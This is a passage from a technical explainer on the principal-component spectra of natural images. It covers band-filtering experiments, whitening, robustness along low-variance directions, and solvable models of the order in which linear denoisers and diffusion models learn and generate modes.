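Halving these values of γ would give an eigenvalue exponent of 1.6 to 1.8, and fewer than 25 modes would hold 90% of the variance, but Buchala and colleagues needed 350. The Fourier spectrum of a single photograph includes the average face, which the covariance matrix leaves out. Buchala and colleagues also aligned the faces and corrected their brightness, which removed much of the remaining smooth variation. Aligned faces also violate the stationarity that the half-of-γ rule requires, so α has to be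 estimated directly from their covariance matrix.

### The trailing modes

In varied photographs, the trailing modes are fine waves, many in opposed colours, that carry the sharpness of edges and the grain of textures. Their variance is so small that noise can make up a large part of it. Independent pixel noise with variance σ² adds σ² to every eigenvalue. In the grid of nine pixels, a σ² of 0.02 would raise the first eigenvalue from 6.42 to 6.44 and the last from 0.027 to 0.047. Noise would then make up 0.3% of the variance of the uniform mode and over 40% of the variance of the checkerboard.

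The share of noise in the tail of a real spectrum varies between image collections. Ramesh and colleagues estimated the noise in M3ED, a set of recordings that includes drives through cities and forests, by measuring how much pixels varied within patches of uniform brightness. Their estimate of the noise variance was 1.41, well below the smallest eigenvalue, so most of the variance in M3ED's trailing modes is not sensor noise.

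But the method assumes that the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, which is no longer true once camera software fills in colours or compresses the file. Compression also leaves traces that would hardly show in a uniform patch, such as rounding errors around edges and faint steps between blocks. We therefore can't use the M3ED estimate to work out how much of the tail is real texture and how much is processing.

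Some trailing modes have no variance. In *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?*, Hillman found that the covariance matrix of MNIST has a rank of only about 711, although each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. About 73 eigenvalues are therefore zero. The dataset's 60,000 pictures are more than enough to give every mode some variance, so a shortage of samples isn't the cause. The main reason is that the digits sit in the middle of the frame and some pixels near the border are black in every picture. Each of these pixels has zero variance and removes one dimension. Pixels that are almost always black can remove a few more. For example, if two pixels are lit only in the same single picture, they are perfectly correlated and together add one dimension instead of two.

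Rounding error turns eigenvalues that should be exactly zero into tiny numbers, so the count of zero eigenvalues changes by a few depending on numerical precision. Their eigenvectors are arbitrary, because any combination of pixels that are constant across images has zero variance. Photographs rarely have such pixels, but blur and compression leave directions in which photographs barely vary, and the eigenvectors there are almost as arbitrary.

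### Why a single eigenvector is hard to interpret

Interpreting modes one at a time is reasonable at the top of the spectrum, where the eigenvalues are far apart, but further down sampling error mixes neighbouring modes. For Gaussian data, the share of sample mode i that lies along a different true mode j is on average about

λ_i λ_j / [T (λ_i − λ_j)²]

as long as the result is small. The share is the squared product of the two eigenvectors, and T is the number of pictures. For a power law with an exponent of 1.3 and 50,000 pictures, only 0.13% of mode 10 lies along mode 11. At rank 100, about 12% of the mode lies along the next one and a similar amount along the one before. With 5,000 pictures, this much mixing already occurs at rank 30.

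Modes mix mostly with their neighbours in rank. The eigenvalue gap to a mode two ranks away is about twice the gap to an adjacent mode, so that mode's share of the mixture is about a quarter as large. A group of neighbouring modes is therefore much more stable than any single mode in it.

Loukas (2017), in *The spectral leaking phenomenon in principal component estimation*, shows this with the handwritten nines in MNIST. He treated the covariance matrix of the test pictures as the truth and estimated one of its leading modes from samples of the training pictures. The estimate matched the true mode poorly, but most of the rest of the estimate lay along modes with similar eigenvalues. The error was much smaller when he compared the estimate with the span of the true mode and its nearest neighbours. The poor match for the single mode is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the test set has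 only about 1,000 nines for 784 pixels, which makes its own modes inaccurate.

Ramesh and colleagues tested larger groups of eigenvectors on CIFAR-10. They drew 50 random samples at each of three sizes, from 5,000 to 20,000 pictures, and divided each sample's eigenvectors into ten bands of about 300. Corresponding bands from different samples covered similar sets of patterns, and the leading bands agreed more closely than the trailing ones. Some of this agreement arises because the samples overlap, since two samples of 20,000 from a training set of 50,000 share many of their pictures. Even so, claims about the last 300 eigenvectors as a group have much better support than claims about a single one, such as eigenvector 2,900.

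The sign of a mode is also arbitrary. The online tutorial *Principal Component Analysis* explains that replacing a mode with its negative flips the signs of the coefficients but leaves the variance unchanged. Two programs can therefore return the same gradient with the light side at opposite ends, top or bottom.

Even a perfectly estimated mode rarely corresponds to anything in the scene. In a ring of 32 pixels with one half light and the other dark, the wave with one cycle holds 81% of the squared contrast and the wave with three cycles holds 9%. The waves with 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cycles hold the remaining 10%, and without them the two edges would be blurred. Moving the edges by one pixel changes the coefficients at all eight frequencies. An object such as a wheel has many edges in different directions, so its outline depends on hundreds of modes from both ends of the spectrum.

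## Experiments that remove or rescale parts of the spectrum

Because an outline is spread over hundreds of modes, deleting some of them damages a picture without necessarily hiding what it shows. Researchers can therefore measure how much each part of the spectrum matters for a task by removing modes from every picture, or changing their variances, and checking how well a network can still do the task.

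### Training on part of the spectrum

Ramesh and colleagues ran a broad set of these tests in 2024. They kept one band of modes in each image, turned the result back into pixels, and trained a new network on the filtered images. They then tested it on new images filtered the same way.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used blocks of consecutive eigenvectors as the bands and a 16-layer Wide-ResNet as the network. A Wide-ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Accuracy fell from the leading bands to the trailing ones, but it was still 20% on the last band, twice the 10% expected from guessing.

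ImageNet's covariance matrix was too large to decompose, so Ramesh and colleagues instead kept rings of Fourier waves with similar frequencies. Using only waves of 30 to 45 cycles per picture, a ResNet-50 (another convolutional network) classified 65% of pictures correctly into 1,000 categories, compared with the usual 76% or so for whole pictures. In a picture 256 pixels wide, that ring contains about 5% of the waves and, if γ is between 2 and 2.4, roughly 4% to 8% of the variance. People could not recognise the example picture filtered this way.

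The ring results make usefulness look more evenly spread across the spectrum than the eigenvector-band results do, partly because outer rings contain more waves. The ring from 30 to 45 cycles has about 3,500 waves per colour, while all the frequencies up to 15 cycles have only about 700. The leading modes are therefore individually more useful than the ring results suggest.

Edges help explain why one band can be enough. Removing the waves with one and three cycles from the half-light, half-dark ring in the previous section leaves only 10% of its squared contrast. But the remaining waves still mark where the edges are, because the pixels next to each edge keep three quarters of their original contrast, while those more than two pixels away keep less than a fifth.

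Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perception tasks are highly redundant, meaning that different bands carry much of the same information about the answer. They found similar results for estimating depth, tracking motion between video frames and labelling each pixel by object type. In one depth test, the error was still low when they kept only four narrow rings, centred on 5, 30, 50 and 80 cycles, which held less than 20% of the power.

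They also tried to measure redundancy by splitting the information that two CIFAR-10 bands carry about the label into a shared part, a part unique to each band, and a part available only from both together. They found little unique information outside the leading band. But their formula sets the shared part equal to the smaller of the two bands' totals, so the less informative band can never have unique information. For example, with four equally common classes, one band might separate animals from vehicles while the other separates large things from small ones. Each band would give one bit, and the two bits would be unrelated, yet the formula would count one bit as shared. The accuracy results are better evidence of redundancy, particularly the finding that each band added to the leading ones improves accuracy less than the one before.

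### Networks trained on whole pictures

Ramesh and colleagues also trained networks on unfiltered images and filtered only the test images. On ImageNet, removing the frequencies below 30 cycles reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level. A network trained from scratch on only some of the remaining frequencies had reached 65%. The high frequencies therefore contain enough information to classify most images, but a network trained normally cannot classify images from them alone.

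They interpret this as evidence that trained networks rely mostly on the leading end of the spectrum and use little of the rest. That may be right, but a test picture without its shading is unlike anything in the training data, so a network could fail on it even if it normally uses fine detail together with the coarse pattern. Retraining avoids this problem, but a retrained network can adapt to whatever is left. Its accuracy therefore shows how much a network can get from a band, which may be more than an ordinary network gets from it.

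### Which end is worth more?

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained two ResNet-9s, which are small convolutional networks, on TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 categories and pictures 64 pixels wide. The network trained on the trailing modes that explain 20% of the variance was more accurate than the one trained on the leading modes that explain 90%.

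| Pictures | Network | Part kept | Test accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | Last band of eigenvectors | 20% | 10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Waves of 30 to 45 cycles | 65% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on whole pictures | Waves of 30 cycles or more, in testing only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-9 | Leading modes, 90% of variance | 45% | 0.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-9 | Trailing modes, 20% of variance | 55% | 0.5% |

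Both studies can be right because they divide the spectrum differently. On CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues compared bands with equal numbers of eigenvectors, whereas Balestriero and LeCun cut the spectrum by share of variance. A TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 values. If its eigenvalues followed a power law with an exponent of 1.3, the leading 90% of the variance would take about 360 eigenvectors. The trailing 20% would take more than 12,200, all but about the first 67. The two sets overlap because their shares add up to more than 100%. The 12,200 eigenvectors can be more useful together than the 360, even if each of the 360 is more useful than a typical trailing one.

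The trailing set also contains more than very fine detail. If all the modes were brightness waves, rank 67 would correspond to a frequency of about 5 cycles per picture, and with colour modes mixed in the frequency would be lower. The trailing pictures therefore keep most outlines and lose mainly overall brightness, colour and broad shading. The leading set would stop at about 11 cycles per picture, so its pictures are blurred. Ramesh and colleagues make the same point about how the two studies cut the spectrum, and say that the numerical results do not conflict.

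Balestriero and LeCun show that a mode's variance is a poor predictor of its usefulness for classification. The trailing modes lost their advantage on collections of images without backgrounds, probably because most of the variance in images of digits on a plain background comes from the digit's shape, while much of the variance in photographs comes from lighting and scenery.

*Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) fits this exception. It uses a network to classify images of handwritten digits from their responses to a fixed set of light and dark patterns. When the network used only part of the set, the coarsest patterns, those with the fewest switches between light and dark, gave the highest accuracy. Coarse patterns overlap heavily with the leading eigenvectors, though the patterns are not themselves eigenvectors.

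Balestriero and LeCun also measured how well a linear model could reproduce the training labels from the first k modes. For background-free pictures, a fifth of the modes was enough. For TinyImageNet, the fit improved linearly until every mode was included, which they interpret as a severe mismatch between the modes that matter for reconstruction and those that matter for classification. However, randomly shuffled labels would also give a straight line on average, because each additional mode lets the model fit slightly more of the training set by chance. The 55% accuracy on new pictures is much stronger evidence that the trailing modes are useful.

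Another of their experiments changed the training goal instead of the pictures. They trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, on ten ImageNet categories. One network in each pair learned only to rebuild pictures, and the other also learned to classify them. The two could have the same reconstruction error while their classification accuracy differed, from 50% to almost 90%. Information that matters a lot for classification can therefore have almost no effect on the squared reconstruction error.

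### Hiding components instead of patches

This mismatch is a problem for methods that learn from unlabelled pictures by reconstructing them. A common remedy is to damage the picture first and train the network to repair it, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding independent Gaussian noise to the pixels does not help a linear autoencoder. The proof comes down to a short calculation. If a mode has variance λ and the noise has variance σ², the best linear estimate multiplies the noisy coefficient by λ/(λ + σ²), which lowers the squared error by

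λ² / (λ + σ²)

This quantity increases with λ at every noise level, so a model that can keep only k modes keeps the same k leading modes as it would without noise.

Masking patches of an image can change which modes a model keeps. In linear calculations, masking helped with CIFAR-100 but mostly hurt with a dataset of Arabic digits, whose leading modes were already useful.

In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained a network to take an image rebuilt from a random subset of its principal components and predict the rest. They set the share of variance that the hidden components account for, and about 20% worked well on all five datasets they tried. They compared this method with a standard masked autoencoder, which hides square patches, using a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) for both. To evaluate each network, they froze it and trained a linear classifier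 on its output.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hide 75% of patches, the usual setting | 41.7% | 11.5% |
| Hide the best share of patches | 50.7% | 15.5% |
| Hide the best share of component variance | 59.0% | 22.5% |

Hidden principal components are harder to guess by simple means than hidden patches. Neighbouring patches are correlated, so a network can fill in much of a hidden patch by continuing the shading around it. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so the best linear guess for a hidden coefficient is its average. To do better, the network has to use relationships that the covariance matrix leaves out, such as the way waves line up at an edge. Bizeul and colleagues emphasise a different advantage of hiding components: it leaves some trace of every object, whereas hiding patches can cover a small object completely. Their experiment does not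 distinguish between the two explanations.

This result also gives little evidence about which end of the spectrum matters, because the hidden components come from all over it. The advantage shrank after further training of the whole network on labelled pictures, to 84.8% against 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and 44.5% against 42.8% on TinyImageNet. The best shares of variance to hide were chosen using labels, which a truly unlabelled setting would not have. But even when the share varied at random between 10% and 90%, hiding components beat the best patch setting in the frozen-network test on four of the five collections, all except CIFAR-10.

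### Whitening

Whitening gives every mode the same variance. If the spectrum's exponent is 1.3, this raises the share of total variance in the last two thirds of CIFAR-10's modes from about 3% to two thirds. It also amplifies any noise in those modes.

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, explain why this can make a network worse at handling new pictures. Their theory covers networks whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron and whose initial weights favour no direction. In one step of gradient descent, the first layer's output z for a picture x changes by

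Δz(x) = −η Σ_a g_a (x_a · x)

where x_a is a training picture, g_a is the slope of the loss with respect to the first layer's output for that picture, and η is the step size. The dot product x_a · x multiplies the two pictures value by value and adds up the results, so it is large when they are similar. What the network learns from one picture therefore carries over to another only through their dot product. Wadia and colleagues prove that, apart from the training labels, the dot products between pictures are all the information about the data that the predictions can depend on.

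How much whitening damages this information depends on the number of pictures n and the number of values per picture d. If n is no larger than d, whitening makes the dot product of every pair of different pictures zero, so two photographs of the same frog are no more similar than photographs of a frog and a truck. If the whitening is computed from the training and test pictures together, nothing carries over from training to testing and accuracy falls to chance. If it is computed from the training pictures alone, some similarity between training and test pictures survives, so the network can still interpolate between its training examples, though poorly.

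When the number of pictures n exceeds the dimension d, whitening removes only part of the information that can affect predictions. Wadia and colleagues count the numbers needed to describe this information. Whitening reduces the count from nd − d(d − 1)/2 to (n − d)d. The difference, d(d + 1)/2, is the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. For CIFAR-10, this is about 4.7 million, regardless of n. That is 62% of the original count for 4,000 pictures but only 3% for 50,000, so the theory predicts little harm when n is much larger than d.

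The experiments agree with the theory for small datasets. Linear models and fully connected networks scored at chance when there were fewer images than dimensions and the whitening included the test set. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at chance until the dataset had more than 276 images, because only about that many of its 784 dimensions have an eigenvalue above a hundred-thousandth of the largest. Accuracy then recovered slowly, and for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of 20% remained even with over ten times as many images as dimensions.

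For large datasets, a better explanation is that training on unwhitened data learns high-variance modes first, so stopping early leaves out many of the noisy ones. Whitening removes that order, so a linear model fits signal and noise together. If training continues to the end, a linear model with more pictures than dimensions makes the same predictions with or without whitening. Errors in estimating the covariance matrix from a small sample are not the main problem, because results improved only slightly when Wadia and colleagues whitened small training sets using all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

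The theory does not cover convolutional networks, but whitening also lowered the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy began to recover before n reached d, probably because the network's small sliding filters already build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

Although whitening reduced accuracy, it made training much faster. With large datasets, fully connected networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through the data. Milder rescaling may keep some of the speed and some of the accuracy. For linear models, whitening the data is equivalent to using Newton's method, which rescales each training step by the curvature of the loss. Wadia and colleagues weakened this rescaling in a small convolutional network trained on 10,240 pictures, so that it evened out only the directions of highest curvature. At intermediate settings, the network trained faster than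 with ordinary gradient descent and had a lower test loss. The full spread of the eigenvalues is therefore not always best for learning. By the time of their study, whitening had largely been replaced in practice by batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network instead of whitening the pictures beforehand.

### Corruption along directions that barely vary

A direction with no variance in the training pictures cannot help a network classify them, but it can cause errors on corrupted test pictures. A first-layer neuron takes the dot product of the picture with its weights w. If corruption moves a test picture a distance s along such a direction v, the neuron's input changes by s(w · v). The training pictures never vary along v, so they provide no evidence about what w · v should be.

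Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian neural networks are highly sensitive to corruption along directions in which the training data have no variance. These models average the predictions of many networks, whose weights are drawn at random from settings that fit both the training data and a prior (an initial assumption about likely weights). Along a direction v without variance, the draws follow the prior alone, so w · v is random in each network. Corruption along v then adds a random signal to each one.

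A Bayesian ResNet-20 beat an ordinary one by over 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but scored only 44% on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. To test whether low-variance modes could explain this, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and added noise to the test pictures along the 50 modes with the lowest variance. The noise badly affected the Bayesian average but hardly affected ordinarily trained networks. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 modes with the highest variance.

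Ordinary training avoids this problem because it usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes w · v to zero when the data do not constrain it. Without the penalty, w · v stays at its initial value, and most networks start with small weights. Networks trained without the penalty were still fairly robust in these tests, but larger initial weights made them more vulnerable to most kinds of corruption. Undetermined weights therefore reduce robustness mainly when something, such as the Bayesian prior, makes them large.

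As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior based on the covariance matrix. It gives the first-layer weights a variance along each mode proportional to the mode's eigenvalue, plus a small constant, so the weights stay close to zero along trailing modes. For a convolutional network on MNIST with added Gaussian noise, this prior raised the accuracy of the Bayesian average from 32.7% to 58.3%, which supports their explanation. It did little for that network against fog or extra brightness, both of which shift the average level of the whole image.

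Suppressing the trailing modes also hurts performance if the task depends on them. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on many different wallpapers. Their prior would restrict the weights needed to read the digits more than those that respond to the wallpaper if the wallpaper accounted for far more of the variance than the digits.

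## Solvable models of which modes are learned first

In linear models, ordinary training tends to learn high-variance modes first, and a few lines of algebra show why. Similar algebra applies to simple diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and it shows which features of a network would change the order of learning.

### Linear regression

Suppose a model predicts a number y from a picture. It multiplies the picture's coefficient on each mode by a weight w_n and adds up the results. If w*_n is the best weight for mode n, the mean squared error splits into one term per mode, because the coefficients are uncorrelated:

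L = L_min + Σ_n λ_n (w_n − w*_n)²

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of this error, which is 2λ_n(w_n − w*_n). For small steps of size η, the distance to the best weight after training time τ is

w_n(τ) − w*_n = [w_n(0) − w*_n] e^(−2ηλ_nτ)

The weight on a high-variance mode converges quickly because images differ a lot along it, so a wrong weight causes large errors and gets a strong correction. With an eigenvalue exponent of 1.3, mode 100 takes about 400 times as long to learn as mode 1. After ten times as much training, roughly six times as many modes have reached the same stage.

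Taking larger steps doesn't solve this, because the leading mode limits the step size for all the others. Each step multiplies the error along mode n by 1 − 2ηλ_n. Once η exceeds 1/λ_1, this factor is below −1 for mode 1, and its weight overshoots further at every step. At η = 1/(2λ_1), mode 1 converges in a single step, while the error along mode 100 shrinks by only 0.25% per step.

A mode's eigenvalue sets how fast the model learns its weight, so higher-variance modes are learned first, but only among the modes that the target y depends on. If y is unrelated to mode 1, the best weight for that mode is zero, and a model that starts from zero has nothing to learn there. If y depends only on mode 100, the model learns that mode first, however slowly.

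*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) separates these two influences in models that learn to solve the Poisson equation, which turns a pattern of sources, such as heaters in a plate, into the resulting pattern of temperatures. In the linear models, the order in which waves are learned depends on how much the training inputs vary at each frequency, even though the equation damps fine waves strongly and coarse waves therefore dominate the answers. When the inputs had equal variance at all frequencies, the gap in accuracy between coarse and fine waves disappeared.

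### A linear denoiser

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, applied this kind of analysis to diffusion models, which rely on a denoiser that learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. They studied a linear denoiser with separate weights for each noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel.

Along a mode with variance λ, the denoiser multiplies the noisy coefficient by a weight w. Its mean squared error is

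E(w) = (1 − w)²λ + w²σ²

The first term is the part of the picture that the denoiser removes by mistake, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The best compromise is the factor from the previous section:

w* = λ/(λ + σ²)

This is called optimal shrinkage. It keeps modes whose variance is far above the noise and suppresses those far below it. The slope of the error is 2(λ + σ²)(w − w*), so

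w(τ) − w* = [w(0) − w*] e^(−2η(λ + σ²)τ)

The rate is λ + σ² instead of λ because the inputs are noisy pictures, whose variance along the mode is λ + σ². Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, separately derived the same kind of rate for a denoiser that predicts the noise instead of the clean picture.

Noise considerably narrows the differences between modes. In the table, the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1.3, scaled so that λ_1 = 1, and the noise variance σ² equals λ_10, or about 0.05.

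| Mode | Variance λ | Best weight | Convergence time, relative to mode 1 | The same without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |
| 3,072 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 21 | 34,000 |

The weights for mode 100 converge about 20 times more slowly than those for mode 1. The weights for the 2,972 modes after that converge hardly more slowly than those for mode 100, because nearly all of the variance in the denoiser's input along these modes is noise.

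The training loss is a poor guide to progress on the trailing modes because it can look almost flat while much of the spectrum is still unlearned. If the weights start at zero, learning a mode lowers the error by the amount λ²/(λ + σ²) from the previous section, which at this noise level is about 8,000 times as large for mode 1 as for mode 100.

These results do not require the images to be Gaussian. Wang and Pehlevan show that what a linear model learns under squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of its training data. The model would learn the same thing from a collection of photographs as from Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance.

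### From weights to generated pictures

A diffusion model starts from strong noise and calls its denoiser repeatedly as the noise level falls. In Wang and Pehlevan's version, the coefficient c of the emerging picture on a mode changes with the noise level according to

dc/dσ = (1 − w) c/σ

The coefficient shrinks in proportion to the noise if w is 0 and stays constant if w is 1. With fully trained weights, a mode shrinks along with the noise while σ² is far above λ, then slows down and settles at a variance of about λ once σ² is far below λ.

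If all the weights start at zero, those at noise levels with σ² well above λ are already close to their best values. The weights that have to grow are those where σ² is below λ, and there the rate λ + σ² lies between λ and 2λ. A mode therefore takes a time roughly proportional to 1/λ to appear during training, even though some of its weights converge much sooner.

Adding up the effect over all noise levels gives an approximate formula for the variance λ̃ of the generated pictures along the mode:

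ln(λ̃/σ_min²) ≈ (1 − e^(−2ηλτ)) ln(λ/σ_min²)

where σ_min is the small noise level at which generation stops. On a logarithmic scale, the variance is halfway to its target when τ is about ln 2/(2ηλ). Wang and Pehlevan's exact formula departs slightly from this. For their noise range, from 80 down to 0.002, it implies that mode 100 takes about 350 times as long as mode 1.

The factor of 20 in the table and the factor of 350 here are consistent. At a noise variance of 0.05, the denoiser should remove about 95% of the noisy coefficient on mode 100, so quick convergence at that noise level contributes little to the generated image. Generating mode 100 properly depends on noise variances below 0.0025, where its weights converge much more slowly than those of mode 1.

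The starting weights determine whether a mode has to grow or shrink. If every weight starts at 0.5, an untrained model with this noise range generates pictures with a variance of 0.16 along every mode. In the power-law example, only the first four modes have more variance than that, so they must grow while the rest shrink. Early pictures therefore contain far too much fine noise. The growing and shrinking modes follow separate curves, and modes that start close to their targets have no meaningful emergence time.

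Wang and Pehlevan suggest that unlearned trailing modes may explain familiar faults in generated pictures, such as badly drawn finger joints and letters. Stopping training early could leave fine detail with the wrong variance, but a hand with six fingers may have normal variance along every mode. The number and position of fingers depend on how the image's component waves line up, which a linear denoiser cannot learn.

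### Two layers

A second layer changes the shape of the learning curve. In Wang and Pehlevan's two-layer denoiser, the second layer uses the same weights as the first in transposed form, so the overall weight w on a mode is a square. If the starting weights do not mix the modes, w changes at the rate

dw/dτ = 8η[λ − (λ + σ²)w]w

The factor w at the end makes growth slow at first, because each layer's correction is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which is still small. A weight that starts at exactly zero stays there. Otherwise, growth speeds up and then levels off near λ/(λ + σ²), giving an S-shaped curve.

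Starting from a weight Q, the solution is

1/w(τ) = 1/w* + (1/Q − 1/w*) e^(−8ηλτ)

Wang and Pehlevan use as the emergence time the point at which 1/w has covered half the distance to its final value, which is ln 2/(8ηλ). At that time, w equals the harmonic mean of its starting and final values, which is very early in its growth if Q is small. For example, a weight that starts at 0.01 and is heading for 1 has only reached about 0.02 by then, and takes 6.6 times as long to reach 0.5. The emergence time of the generated variance again varies roughly as 1/λ.

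The noise no longer appears in the rate. At a noise variance of 0.05, mode 100 now takes 400 times as long as mode 1 by this measure, compared with 20 times in the one-layer model. The noise drops out because deep linear networks learn a mode faster the more strongly it links input and output, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. For a denoiser, this strength is the covariance between the noisy coefficient and the clean one, which is λ because the added noise is unrelated to the clean picture.

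In tasks other than denoising, a two-layer linear network with small starting weights can learn a lower-variance mode first. Suppose a task has two outputs. One equals 0.01 times the coefficient on mode 1, whose variance is 1, and the other equals the coefficient on mode 10, whose variance is 0.05. The input-output covariances are 0.01 and 0.05, so the two-layer network begins to learn mode 10 five times as fast as mode 1, whereas a one-layer model learns mode 1 twenty times as fast as mode 10. In denoising, both models learn higher-variance modes first because the target is the picture itself.

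### Convolution

The models described so far have a separate weight for every mode. Most image networks instead use convolution, which applies the same filter weights at every position.

Wang and Pehlevan first consider a filter as wide as the picture. For a row of N pixels with its ends joined, the denoiser's matrix is circulant, so its modes are Fourier waves whatever the pictures show. The weight on wave f converges at the rate

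2Nη(σ² + S(f))

where S(f) is the variance of the pictures along that wave. The network uses each filter weight at N positions and adds up N corrections, which makes learning N times as fast at the same step size. The order is unchanged, except that the variances of waves replace the eigenvalues. In practice, the speed-up may be smaller than it sounds. With plain gradient descent, the largest stable step is also N times smaller, so at their best step sizes the two models would need about the same number of steps.

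A full-width linear filter also loses the layout of the pictures. Wang and Pehlevan show that it learns the same distribution as a linear model trained on every shift of every picture. Trained on aligned faces, it would therefore generate cloudy textures with the right amount of variation at each frequency but no fixed position for the eyes.

Real filters are usually only a few pixels wide, and their weights converge along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix for patches of the same width. The high-variance patch modes are still learned first, but there are few of them. In the open row of three pixels from the earlier sections, the largest eigenvalue is only about 15 times the smallest, so the convergence rates cannot differ by more than that factor.

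A small filter also ties the waves of the whole picture together. A symmetric filter with a centre weight a and side weights b multiplies wave f by

g(f) = a + 2b cos(2πf/N)

Two numbers set the strength of every wave. Increasing b strengthens all the waves with fewer than N/4 cycles and weakens all the finer ones, so the model cannot finish learning one wave before it starts on the next.

Wang and Pehlevan could not find a simple formula for the images that local filters generate, so they calculated the results numerically for FFHQ faces 32 pixels wide. They then fitted the emergence time to a power of the eigenvalue, λ^x, where x = −1 corresponds to the 1/λ law.

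| Filter width in pixels | x for modes that grow | x for modes that shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| 7 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| 11 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| 15 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| 25 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

With the widest filter, a growing mode with a hundredth of another's variance takes about four times as long to emerge. With a 7-pixel filter, the two take the same time, and with a 3-pixel filter, the lower-variance mode emerges in about a ninth of the time. Narrow filters can therefore reverse the order in which growing modes emerge, even though the network is linear.

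Filter width is probably only part of the explanation, because the 25-pixel filter covers most of the picture and still gives an x far from −1. Wang and Pehlevan found that the starting weights matter too. In these calculations, they chose starting weights that make an untrained model generate noise with equal variance along every mode, so many modes begin fairly close to their targets.

### The order of generation

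When a fully trained diffusion model generates a picture, the large shapes settle first and the fine detail last as the noise level σ falls. This order is easy to confuse with the order of learning because the two usually look alike. A mode emerges during training once λ is larger than about 1/(ητ), whereas it settles during generation once λ is larger than about σ².

Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, use the power spectrum to explain the order in which diffusion models generate an image's frequencies. The noise in a standard diffusion model is equally strong at all frequencies, while the power of photographs falls with frequency. As the noise grows, it masks the highest frequencies first and the lowest last. Generation reverses this process, so it begins with the lowest frequencies.

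Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, compares generation by a diffusion model to a language model predicting each word from the words before it. The diffusion model roughly predicts the next finer band of waves from the coarser ones. Dieleman measured a γ of 2.45 for a set of ImageNet photographs. At that slope, a wave with twice the frequency settles at a noise level about 2.3 times lower.

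The comparison with language models is loose, as Dieleman points out, because the transition between settled and unsettled waves is gradual. At any one noise level, the shrinkage formula gives best weights between 0.9 and 0.1 to waves spanning a sixfold range of frequency. A picture 32 pixels wide has only a 16-fold range along a row, so much of its detail is partly settled at the same time. The order also holds only on average, since the power of an individual photograph doesn't fall smoothly with frequency.

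Sound recordings help show that variance sets the order, and that any ordering by frequency follows from it. The average spectrum of Dieleman's speech and music clips peaks at around 300 to 400 hertz and is not a power law. Noise still hides the weakest frequencies first and the strongest last, but this order no longer runs from high frequencies to low ones.

Later measurements support the coarse-to-fine account for images. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) finds that, for handwritten digits, information about coarse bands is concentrated at high noise levels and information about finer bands at lower ones. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) finds that the low frequencies in a model's prediction of the final image resolve early, while the high frequencies are complete only at the very end. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026)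 reports similar trends in the latent codes of modern image and video generators. It uses this order to save computation by starting at low resolution and increasing it during generation.

The order of generation can be changed, however, by choosing different noise. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual noise with noise that has the same power spectrum as the images. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio equal at all frequencies, so the model generates low and high frequencies together.

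Falck and colleagues describe the new method's picture quality as on a par with the standard method's. They measured quality with a score that uses a trained network to compare generated pictures with real ones, and lower scores are better. With 1,000 generation steps, the new method's best score was 13.6 on CIFAR-10, against 13.9 for the standard method, and 19.8 on photographs of churches, against 20.1. On CelebA, the standard method did clearly better, scoring 6.6 against 8.6. Coarse-to-fine generation is therefore unnecessary for good pictures, though it may still help with some collections.

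The new noise improved the finest detail. A simple classifier using only the highest quarter of the frequencies told generated pictures from real ones with 65% accuracy for the standard method and 52% for the new one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Falck and colleagues attribute the standard method's weakness to ordinary noise destroying fine waves quickly, so that the model has to rebuild them in a few steps where its approximation is less accurate.

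Their noise also separates the order of learning from the order of generation in the linear denoiser. If the noise variance along each mode is sλ, with the same s for all modes, the best weight is 1/(1 + s) for every mode, and all the modes settle together during generation. But each weight is learned at a rate proportional to λ(1 + s), so training still takes 400 times as long for mode 100 as for mode 1. Falck and colleagues also divide the squared error at each frequency by the variance of the pictures at that frequency. In a linear denoiser, this would cancel the λ, and all the modes would be learned at the same rate.

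### Which assumptions carry the result

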